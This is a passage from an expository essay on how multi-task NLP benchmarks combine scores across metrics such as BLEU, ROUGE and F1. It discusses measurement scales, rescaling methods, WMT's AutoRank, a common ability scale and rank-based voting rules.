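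Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, describe the extreme case in which one task's metric has a much larger scale than the rest. The ranking by means will then probably match the ranking on that task.

A wide spread may arise because these models differ more in answering questions than in translating. But it can also come from the metric, or from how many of the test items are of middling difficulty, and the scores alone don't show which. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that if improvements come more easily on one task than on another, a mean rewards developers for working on the easier task.

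### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory's general account of when a change of units is harmless begins with *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens classified scales by the changes people can make to the numbers without losing information. For example, people can measure length in either inches or centimetres. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's rule as meaning that people should use only statistics that don't depend on such a choice.

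| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted change | Does "A has a higher mean than B" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, such as the hardness of minerals | Order | Any function that keeps the order | Not always |
| Interval, such as temperature in Celsius | Order and the size of differences | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | Yes |
| Ratio, such as length | Order, differences and ratios | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | Yes |

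(Stevens's fourth type, the nominal scale, covers numbers that are only labels, such as those on football shirts.)

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, use sparkling wine to show how means can mislead on an ordinal scale. European rules sort these wines into classes by sweetness. If each class is numbered by its upper sugar limit, five bottles from one winery average 14.6 and five from another average 14.2. Squaring the numbers keeps the classes in the same order but changes the averages to 305.8 and 534.2, so the second winery now has the higher average.

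This can't happen on an interval scale, because the mean of ax + b is a times the old mean, plus b. For example, the city with the higher mean temperature in Celsius also has the higher mean in Fahrenheit. Ferrante and colleagues call a statement "meaningful" if no permitted change of scale can alter whether it is true. In this technical sense, "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful, because it is false whether weight is measured in kilograms or pounds.

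The proof for interval scales depends on using the same a for every number. In a benchmark with several metrics, each task has its own unit. Let d(t) be model A's lead over model B on task t, negative where A is behind. If the scores on each task change from s to a(t)s + b(t), the difference between the two overall scores becomes

[a(1)d(1) + a(2)d(2) + … + a(T)d(T)] / T

The constants b(t) have cancelled out, which leaves the units a(t). If A is ahead on some tasks and B on others, some choice of units puts A first and another puts B first. A model wins under every choice of units only if it is ahead on at least one task and behind on none. So "mT5 has a higher mean than mBART-50" would not be meaningful even if BLEU, ROUGE and F1 were all flawless interval scales. Ferrante and colleagues note that participants in the long debate over Stevens's rules have always assumed that the values in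 an average come from one scale, and they liken averaging across scales to "mixing apples with oranges".

### What kind of scale are BLEU, ROUGE and F1?

All three metrics have a true zero and well-defined units as counts of shared text. It is much less clear that they are interval scales for quality, on which a gain of a given size would mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Equal increases in shared text don't raise BLEU by equal amounts. BLEU takes the fourth root of a product, so going from 100 matching four-word runs to 200 raises the score by 19% if everything else stays the same, while the next 100 matches raise it by a further 11%. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, leave open whether a gain from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61, because they lack the data to tell.

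F1 has a different problem. Ferrante and colleagues study information retrieval, the field that evaluates search engines, where precision and recall count relevant documents instead of matching words. For a single search topic, they found that precision, recall and F1 are interval scales. Across topics, the unit of recall changes. With one relevant document, recall can only be 0 or 1. With three, it moves in steps of a third. On one standard test collection, precision and recall ranked the search systems identically on every topic, yet the two rankings by average score had a Kendall's τ of only 0.86. (Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.)

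This is also true of token F1 and ROUGE. One more matching word adds 20 points of recall when the reference has five words and 5 points when it has twenty, so even an average over a single test set mixes units to some extent.

Many statisticians reject Stevens's rules, and Velleman and Wilkinson set out the standard criticisms in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Stevens himself was not strict about the rules. He granted means on ordinal scales "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, though he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

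Researchers disagree about averaging reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant search result. Suppose engine A puts that result at positions 1 and 4 for two searches, and engine B puts it at position 2 both times. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B has the better average position, 2 to 2.5. Ferrante and colleagues attribute this conflict to the unequal steps between the metric's values. Moffat replies in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) that unequal steps are fine if there is an outside reason for them. If research showed that a page was worth 1 cent to users with the right result first and half a cent with it second, reciprocal rank would be right for those users, and A would be the better engine. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), by Ferrante and colleagues,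 answers that interval scales need equal spacing by definition and that Moffat missed the point about meaningfulness.

Moffat seems right that a scale with justified values is better than an evenly spaced one. But this argument doesn't support a plain mean of BLEU, ROUGE-2 and F1, because it requires a reason for the values, and there is no such reason for treating a point on each metric as equal.

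### The same metric in another language or dataset

Points on the same metric aren't always comparable. BanglaT5 has a BLEU of 31.3 in one translation direction and 17.4 in the other, but this doesn't show that it translates nearly twice as well in the first. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) explains that Turkish often uses one word where English needs several, so an English translation has more chances for a partial match, which unfairly raises scores for translation into English. The paper concludes that BLEU can only be used to compare models when the target language and the way of splitting text into tokens stay the same.

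Tokenisation can change scores within one language too. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, and released SacreBLEU to standardise the configuration. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) notes that splitting text into smaller pieces can raise BLEU artificially, and that splitting at spaces doesn't work for Burmese or Khmer, which don't separate words with spaces. Similarly, the software BanglaNLG uses for ROUGE-2 reduces Bangla words to their stems so that different forms of a word can match.

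A point on a learned metric can also vary in meaning. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that differences in COMET are not comparable between translation directions or between different starting scores, and that an outlying score in one direction can distort an average over many directions.

The same is true of F1 on different datasets. In *skLEP*, models should exceed 95 on a task that labels the grammar of each word, but reach only about 75 on question answering. One more point removes a fifth of the remaining error at 95 and a twenty-fifth at 75. The point gained at 95 may or may not be more valuable, depending on what the user cares about, but there is no obvious reason to treat the two as equal.

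### Measured exchange rates

Within translation, researchers can estimate exchange rates from human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues took 6,530 pairs of translation systems and checked how often each metric preferred the same system as human raters, depending on the size of the gap in scores. These are the gaps that each metric needs for a given level of agreement, taken from smooth curves that they fitted to the results. (COMET-22 is the 2022 version of COMET.)

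| Agreement with raters | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEU points per COMET-22 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.45 | 4.0 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | none |

A plain average of BLEU and COMET-22 would thus give a BLEU improvement four or five times as much credit as a COMET-22 improvement that is equally likely to reflect the raters' preference. No single multiplier fully corrects this, because the ratio between equivalent improvements varies. At 90% agreement with the raters there is no ratio to use, since across all pairs BLEU never reaches that level, however large the gap in scores.

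The rate also depends on which systems are compared. Raters agree with a gap of 2 BLEU about 90% of the time when one system is an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams built the two systems.

These figures measure confidence that one system is better, not how much better it is, and they cover only translation. Relating BLEU to ROUGE-2 on headlines would require people to judge how much better a headline must be to make up for a slightly worse translation.

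### Does it matter in practice?

These metrics all run from 0 to 100, but models' actual scores can fall in very different ranges. In BanglaNLG, scores range from 55 to 72 on question answering and from 2 to 5 on cross-lingual summaries. The shared scale is therefore a weak defense of averaging, though it is usually offered along with the argument that good models tend to do well on all the metrics.

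BanglaT5 beats four of its five rivals on every task, so they would stay behind it however points on different tasks were weighted. The fifth, XLM-ProphetNet, is one point better at dialogue, but it would overtake BanglaT5 only if a dialogue point counted for more than 30 points on any other task. The main finding of the BanglaNLG experiments, that BanglaT5 comes first, therefore doesn't depend on the units, though second place does.

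*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools in financial tasks, also provides good evidence for the reply. It averages nine metrics for 13 models. Dropping any one metric left Kendall's τ at 0.974 or higher, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. By comparison, τ is 0.6 for BanglaNLG without question answering. But *FinTrace* normalises its metrics before averaging them, and they all describe the same attempts at the same tasks, so close agreement is to be expected.

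Colombo and colleagues compared rankings by mean score with rankings that ignore the size of the gaps between scores. On GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the two methods chose the same best system, and their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 to 0.92. They disagreed more about lower-ranked systems, and the third-best system on XTREME by mean score was sixth by the other method. On nine datasets of generated text, τ was only 0.01 to 0.52. Part of that drop is probably due to ranking the systems on each output separately, which differs more from taking the mean.

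Zhang and Hardt tested the effect of units more directly. Replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones shrinks the differences between models on that task but, on average, keeps the models in the same order. They searched for the amounts of shrinkage on each task that would change the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, they never shrank one task to less than half the scale of another. In the worst case they found, 13% of all pairs among the top 100 models still reversed, and one model moved about 45 places.

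When they allowed much stronger shrinkage, 54% of pairs changed order on OpenLLM, compared with 11% on GLUE and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble each other more. Across the benchmarks they studied, the more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more the overall ranking depended on the units. The reply therefore holds for benchmarks whose tasks give largely similar rankings, but there a single task would give nearly the same ranking. A benchmark combines translation, summarisation and dialogue because a model may be good at one and bad at another.

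### Scores without natural units

Most benchmark scores have no natural unit, meaning one that measures something outside the test, such as minutes of work or dollars. The share of questions a model answers correctly depends on which questions the designers chose, so a ten-point gain may be a large advance in one part of the range and a small one in another.

Newer benchmarks that don't use BLEU or ROUGE still draw this complaint. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on one science test, while scores on a programming test range from 0.4 to 0.99. It argues that a weighted average of raw scores would mix difficulty, scale and spread into "a single number that means little", and rates models by head-to-head comparisons instead.

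*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do office and other professional work, likewise finds that scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because they differ in unit and strictness. But it also describes OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a test of office work that weights each task by how long it took a person or by an estimate of its price. Such weights could provide a common unit, since an hour of labour is the same unit for a translation as for a headline. They apply to whole tasks, however, so someone would still have to measure how much of a translator's time a model saves when its BLEU rises from 20 to 21.

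## Does rescaling the scores before averaging fix the problem?

Few benchmarks have anything like hours of labour to use as a common unit, so their designers usually rescale the scores instead. Most methods subtract one number from every model's score on a task and divide by another:

rescaled score = (s − a) / b

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, so only the scale factor b matters. Choosing b for each task sets the exchange rates between tasks. The table shows the rates that several rescaling methods produce for the BanglaNLG results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

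| Method | a | b | One point of translation, in question-answering points | One point of cross-lingual summarisation, in question-answering points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Min-max | lowest score | highest minus lowest | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| z-score | mean score | standard deviation | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Ratio to mT5 | 0 | mT5's score | 2.6 | 37 |
| Ratio to BanglaT5 | 0 | BanglaT5's score | 2.9 | 14 |

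These rates come from the models' own scores. None of them comes from evidence about what a better translation or summary is worth.

### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Min-max scaling gives the worst model on each task a 0 and the best a 1. This stops a task from dominating the average just because its scores are spread out. In BanglaNLG, question answering's share of the variance in the overall scores falls from 47% to 18%. The new means are 0.97 for BanglaT5, 0.50 for mBART-50, 0.41 for mT5, 0.34 for XLM-ProphetNet, 0.31 for IndicBART (unified) and 0.22 for IndicBART (separate). Rescaling moves mBART-50 above mT5 and XLM-ProphetNet above IndicBART (unified).

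A z-score is how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the mean for the task. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, so it depends on all the models' scores, whereas min-max scaling uses only the highest and lowest. Here both methods rank the models in the same order.

Both assume that the typical gap between these models matters equally on every task. That's hard to defend when the models are nearly tied on a task, because rescaling then magnifies small differences that may be mostly noise. Cross-lingual summarisation has only 155 test items, yet min-max scaling treats its 3.5-point gap between best and worst as equal to the 16.5-point gap in question answering.

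The result also depends on which other models are in the table. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues had left out BanglaT5, the highest score on most tasks would be lower, which would change the scaling. The min-max means would then be 0.48 for IndicBART (unified) and 0.41 for XLM-ProphetNet, and these two models would swap places although none of their outputs had changed. This can't happen with a plain mean. A leaderboard's maintainers can prevent such swaps by fixing a and b in advance, as Artificial Analysis does when it converts Elo ratings, but they then have to justify the constants.

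### Chance and human levels

Another option is to take the constants from outside the set of models, by setting random guessing to 0 and human performance to 1:

rescaled score = (s − chance) / (human − chance)

*LOT* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports scores that show why rescaling can help. LOT is a benchmark for understanding and writing long Chinese texts. In one of its tasks, a model picks which of two sentences is missing from a story. In another, it picks where a missing sentence belongs.

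| | Choosing the sentence | Choosing the position |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 13.2 |
| LongLM-large | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Humans | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| LongLM-large, rescaled | 0.23 | 0.58 |

LongLM-large, which Guan and colleagues trained, has almost the same accuracy on both tasks. But that accuracy is 58% of the way from guessing to human performance on the second task and only 23% on the first. Adding another model to the table wouldn't change these percentages.

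Rescaling scores between the guessing level and the human level works well for multiple-choice questions, but text generation has no obvious equivalent of guessing, and the human level is hard to determine. In LOT's writing tasks, the human text gets a BLEU score of 100 because it is the reference text being compared with itself. A second writer's equally good sentence would score far lower. Even on the short answers in *SQuAD*, people's answers matched exactly only about three-quarters of the time.

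### Gain over a baseline

Researchers often report how much a new model improves on an older one. Averaging gains measured in points ranks models exactly as the plain mean does, because subtracting the baseline's score only changes a. Averaging relative gains can change the ranking, because each gain is divided by the baseline's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gains for BanglaT5 of up to 9% in absolute terms and 32% in relative terms. The first figure is from question answering, and the second matches summarisation, where BanglaT5 scored 13.7 and the next-best model 10.4, a difference of only 3.3 points.

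LOT builds relative gains into its overall score. Guan and colleagues wanted to encourage work on tasks where models were still far behind people, so they gave each metric the weight

w = H / B

where H is the human score and B is the score of a baseline model, which for the writing tasks is GPT-2. The overall score is the weighted average of the metric scores.

LOT weights ten metric results for writing. On BLEU-2 for supplying a missing sentence, the human text scores 100 and GPT-2 scores 5.76, so this result gets a weight of 100/5.76, or 17.4, which is 42% of the total. The four BLEU results together get 76%, and the other six, which measure variety and how well a story follows its outline, share the remaining 24%.

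Multiplying a model's score S by this weight gives H × (S / B). LOT therefore averages the ratios of a model's scores to GPT-2's, giving more weight to metrics on which the human text scores high. Scoring twice as high as GPT-2 adds the same amount to the average on any metric where the human text scores 100, although this requires 6 more points than GPT-2 on the BLEU-2 result above and 61 more on coverage of the outline. Scoring twice as high on Distinct-1, which measures the variety of words, adds only about a sixth as much for the outlined stories, because the human stories score 15.7 on it.

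The weighting can change the ranking. Under LOT's rule, LongLM-small, the smallest of Guan and colleagues' own models, beats GPT-2 by 20.5 to 19.2 on the writing tasks. If the ten results had equal weights, it would lose by 32.6 to 33.0. More than half of its lead under LOT's rule comes from a 1.7-point advantage in BLEU-2 on the missing sentences.

H / B is a poor guide to where models lag behind people, although it's reasonable to reward progress there. A low BLEU-2 score can mean that GPT-2 wrote a bad sentence or that it wrote a good one in different words from the reference, and LOT gives the metric extra weight in both cases.

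Averages of relative gains also depend on the choice of baseline, which can even reverse the ranking of two models. On BanglaNLG, IndicBART (separate) has a mean ratio of 1.13 when mT5 is the baseline, so it appears to be 13% better. When IndicBART (separate) is the baseline, mT5 has a mean ratio of 1.003 and appears to be slightly better. IndicBART (separate) scores lower than mT5 on five of the six tasks, but its cross-lingual summarisation score is 2.3 times mT5's. A ratio that large raises an ordinary mean more than its inverse, 0.44, lowers it.

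### The geometric mean

The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For T tasks, it is the T-th root of the product of the scores:

G(m) = [s(m, 1) × s(m, 2) × … × s(m, T)]^(1/T)

If every model's score on one task is multiplied by a constant c, the product of each model's scores is also multiplied by c, and its geometric mean over T tasks by c^(1/T). The ranking therefore stays the same. Dividing by a baseline's scores multiplies each task's scores by a constant, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking either. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for this reason in 1986, for computer benchmarks that expressed each machine's speed relative to a reference machine.

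In the previous section, multiplying all the question-answering scores by less than 0.75 put mBART-50 ahead of mT5. With the geometric mean, no such factor can change their order. But mBART-50 is already ahead, and mT5 has fallen to last place:

| Model | Plain mean | Min-max mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 17.9 |
| mBART-50 | 20.6 | 0.50 | 15.2 |
| XLM-ProphetNet | 19.7 | 0.34 | 14.1 |
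| IndicBART (unified) | 20.2 | 0.31 | 13.6 |
| IndicBART (separate) | 19.4 | 0.22 | 13.4 |
| mT5 | 20.8 | 0.41 | 12.8 |

The cause is mT5's cross-lingual summarisation score of 1.7. Without that task, mT5 would be third with a geometric mean of 19.1, just behind mBART-50's 19.4. As with the ROUGE scores in *SCROLLS*, an extra point raises the geometric mean most on the task where a model scores lowest. If mT5's cross-lingual summarisation score rose from 1.7 to 2.7, its geometric mean would rise by 8% and it would pass both versions of IndicBART. Its question-answering score would have to rise from 62 to 99 to have the same effect. A zero on any task would make the overall score zero, as happens with BLEU.

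Someone who needs a model for all six tasks might want a near-failure to count heavily, but the other models are also bad at cross-lingual summarisation, scoring from 3.9 to 5.2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data. It seems wrong for the difference between two very poor results to outweigh mT5's second-best translation score and solid question-answering result.

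The geometric mean also needs a true zero on every task. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the order of the plain means, but it would lift mT5 from sixth to fourth by geometric mean. This matters when designers subtract error rates from 100. Cutting an error rate from 10 to 5 halves the errors but raises the converted score by only 6%, from 90 to 95.

### AutoRank in the WMT translation task

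WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has used rescaling on a large scale in its competition for translation systems. Human evaluation is too expensive to cover every entry, so the organisers first compute AutoRank, which combines rescaled scores from automatic metrics. AutoRank helps them choose which systems people will judge, and it is the official result for the rest.

The 2024 version, described by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, averages two metrics. MetricX compares a translation with a reference and gives lower scores to better translations. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, rates a translation without a reference. AutoRank applies min-max scaling to each, but on a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems:

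1 + (N − 1) × (best − s) / (best − worst)

For example, the system CUNI-GA came second on CometKiwi for English to Czech but only joint 13th on MetricX. Its rescaled scores are 1.2 and 3.4, which average to an AutoRank of 2.3, the fourth-best result. The scale runs to 27, and the worst system is so bad that the others end up close together, so CUNI-GA's mediocre MetricX score has little effect on its average. The same happened for English to German, where 19 systems lie between 1.0 and 4.2.

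The organisers changed the formula in 2025 because of such outliers. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) rescale each metric as

z = (s − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

where a quarter of the systems score below the 25th percentile. They then average the z values and stretch the result to run from 1 to N. The bottom quarter of systems can now be as bad as they like without changing the unit.

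The new formula also changes how much each metric counts relative to the others. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it divides MetricX scores by 4.2, where min-max scaling would have divided them by 12.7. It divides scores from XCOMET, another metric in the COMET family, by 0.168 instead of 0.236. A point of MetricX therefore counts about twice as much relative to XCOMET as it would have under min-max scaling. This shift is a side effect of the organisers' attempt to limit the effect of outliers.

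For most languages, the 2025 version averages five metrics with equal weights. Two of them use the same prompt to have a language model judge the translations, one with GPT-4.1 and the other with Command A, so 40% of the score comes from this method. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the learned metrics often agree closely with one another, which makes them less useful as checks on each other.

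*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports both AutoRank and human scores for 16 language pairs. The system that AutoRank put first also had the best human score in only two of them. In one of those two, English to Bhojpuri, AutoRank consisted of a single metric, a version of chrF, so there was nothing to average.

Agreement over the whole ranking varied widely between language pairs. For English to Icelandic, the AutoRank and human rankings of the 18 judged systems have a Spearman correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). For English to Egyptian Arabic, the correlation is −0.27. In that language pair, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank, but the human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1 got the best human score of any system, 77.0, but had the tenth-best AutoRank of the 18.

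Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics without information about the target language would probably miss. Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first in AutoRank for every other language pair except Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers trained it using a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge similar to AutoRank's.

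No choice of a and b would have solved these problems. Rescaling changes how much each metric counts but not the order of the systems on each metric, so it can't correct a mistake that the metrics share. These comparisons also include only systems that AutoRank had helped to select, so a good system with a bad AutoRank might never have reached the human judges.

### A common ability scale

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how capable each model is from all its scores at once, together with how difficult each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

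score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

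The formula doesn't determine a unique scale. Its predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we halve them all and double every α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

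This approach has two advantages over an average. The first is that models don't need scores on the same set of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, covering fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the rest would overlap enough to compare.

A point can also represent different amounts of capability at different places on a benchmark's scale. According to the formula, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raises the score on WinoGrande from 83% to 93%. On a benchmark with the same α but a difficulty of 2.65, the same step raises it from 26% to 50%. The second gain would count more than twice as much in an average, although both reflect the same increase in capability.

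The capability scale can also be related to a natural unit, human working time, because capability predicts the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The fit is fairly good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is perfect), and an extra 0.1 of capability goes with tasks about 45% longer. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's researchers work, uses the method for its regularly updated Capabilities Index.

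The main assumption is that one number can represent everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues say that this is not literally true and that they chose it for simplicity. Under the formula, a model with a higher C should get a higher score on every benchmark. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images and where Gemini models did better than predicted. The typical errors aren't huge, though, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

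The curve is a less natural fit for text generation. XLM-ProphetNet is the best model in BanglaNLG at dialogue and the worst at translation, summarisation and question answering, and no single value of C can produce that pattern. The curve also needs a realistic maximum. Ho and colleagues use 100%, which makes sense for questions with right answers, but a perfect translator would fall well short of a BLEU score of 100. Someone would have to choose the maximum before fitting the curve, and that choice would affect how much a point of BLEU is worth.

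Hofmann and colleagues applied almost the same formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They fitted it to the answers of 102 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tried both a single ability scale and a separate scale for each benchmark. The single scale gave worse results, so they used the separate scales.

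## Is it better to combine rankings than scores?

Designers can avoid choosing scale factors by ranking the models on each task and ignoring the size of the scores. The benchmark works like an election, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision, has dealt with this kind of problem since the 18th century, and benchmark researchers have borrowed its rules.

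For the two GLGE models discussed earlier, CoQA supplied most of ProphetNet-large's lead over BART-large, but when the models are ranked on each task, CoQA counts no more than any of the other seven. ProphetNet-large still wins, by five tasks to three. One of those five is CNN/DailyMail, where it leads by only 0.1 points, and a slightly different set of test articles might have reversed that result and tied the models at four tasks each. Ranking stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but it gives just as much influence to a task on which the models are almost level.

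Ranks also make it easy to combine metrics where higher is better with metrics where lower is better. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six image models on 12 tasks in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*. Some tasks used scores where higher is better, while others, such as estimating distances, measured error. They ranked the models on each task and averaged the ranks, so they didn't have to decide how to convert errors into scores.

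### Four ways to count the votes

The obvious winner between two models is the one ahead on more tasks, but with three or more models, sensible rules for combining rankings can produce different winners. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four models and five tasks.

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | C | D |
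| 2 | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3 | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | B | A | A | A |

The Borda count gives a model one point for each model ranked below it on a task, then adds up the points across tasks. B gets 2 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9 points, C gets 8, D gets 7 and A gets 6. Ordering models by average rank gives the same result. On BanglaNLG, average rank puts mBART-50 second and mT5 third, the reverse of their order by plain mean.

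Mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tasks. A model's Borda points on a task are the number of models it beats there, so if there are no ties,

mean win rate = Borda points / (T × (m − 1))

where T is the number of tasks. B's mean win rate is 9/15, or 60%, and A's is 40%. The two rules always rank models in the same order, but a win rate is easier to read.

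One model beats another head to head if it ranks higher on more tasks than it ranks lower. A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model head to head. B is one, since it beats A, C and D by three tasks to two each. Many sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner.

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking of all the models that disagrees least with the tasks. Let d(r, r′) be the number of pairs of models that rankings r and r′ put in opposite orders. If r₁ to r_T are the rankings on the T tasks, the Kemeny consensus is the ranking r with the smallest value of

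d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂) + … + d(r, r_T)

The Kemeny consensus here is B, C, D, A. That order conflicts with 12 of the 30 pairwise results (six pairs on five tasks), and every other order conflicts with more. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Kemeny consensus always ranks it first.

All four rules ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. The Borda count and mean win rate still take account of how many places separate two models on a task, which can be a rough guide to the size of the gap. The Kemeny consensus ignores the number of places but still gives more weight to a lead on five tasks than to a lead on three. The test for a Condorcet winner also ignores the size of the majority, because a majority of one task is enough to beat another model.

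These differences can change the winner. Suppose three tasks rank the models X, Y, Z and two tasks rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by three tasks to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Y wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, because X is two places behind Y on the tasks it loses and only one place ahead on the tasks it wins. Whether Y deserves to win depends on whether Z's position between Y and X on those two tasks reflects a real difference in quality.

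### Protection against tasks with large scales

Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny consensus. They cite a 1978 proof that it is the only rule with three properties: it doesn't depend on how the candidates and voters are labeled, it keeps a ranking that two groups of voters agree on when the groups are combined, and it puts a Condorcet winner first. It is hard to compute because twenty models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore use the Borda count as an approximation. The Borda ranking has at most five times the minimum total number of disagreements with the tasks.

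They illustrate the danger of averaging with three systems and six tasks. Lower scores are better here.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

The scores put A first and C last, and the ranks reverse that order. Task 3 causes the whole reversal. Without it, the score sums are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, which give the same order as the ranks.

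Colombo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 systems, 20 tasks and 20 test items per task. They drew system n's scores at random around φ × n, with φ between 0 and 1, so they knew the right ranking in advance, with system 20 the best on average. They then corrupted some tasks by drawing the scores around −n instead, which reverses the order. The table shows how many tasks they had to corrupt to put more than 75% of system pairs in the wrong order, at three values of φ.

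| Method | Corrupted tasks, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 2, 3 and 5 |
| One-level ranking | 5, 7 and 10 |
| Two-level ranking | 10, 11 and 11 |

Both ranking methods start by ranking the systems on every test item. The one-level method adds up all of these rankings in a single Borda count. The two-level method first uses a Borda count to get one ranking per task, then combines the task rankings with a second Borda count.

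The two-level method did about as well as any method could if it treats all tasks alike, since with more than ten corrupted tasks most of the evidence supports the wrong order. But the mean's early failure is partly due to the set-up. Neighbouring systems are φ points apart on a genuine task and a full point apart on a corrupted one. If φ is 0.2, each corrupted task has as much effect on the mean as five genuine tasks, so four of them outweigh the other 16. If φ were 1, the mean should also hold out until about half of the tasks were corrupted. The simulation is good evidence that ranks protect against a misleading task with a large scale, but it says less about misleading tasks in general. (The nearest real equivalent might be an error rate that someone forgot to reverse.)

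Colombo and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on which tasks are included. They picked tasks at random from the GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME leaderboards and compared the ranking on those tasks with the ranking on all of them. The Borda rankings changed less than the rankings by mean score. This is an advantage for a benchmark whose designers could easily have picked other tasks, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

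Combining ranks instead of scores still requires choosing the level at which to rank. On nine datasets of generated text, Kendall's τ between the one-level and two-level rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.28. On every dataset, the two-level ranking agreed more with the mean than with the one-level ranking. These correlations are surprisingly low for two methods that start from the same item rankings, so they deserve some caution.

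### Eight rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Rofin and colleagues compared eight voting rules. Five of them pick B in the small example above, but the other three don't.

| Rule | How it chooses | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on | A and B tie |
| Borda | Points fall by one with each place | B |
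| Threshold | Fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Repeated Borda counts, dropping the lowest model each time | B |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model head to head | B |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus losses | B |
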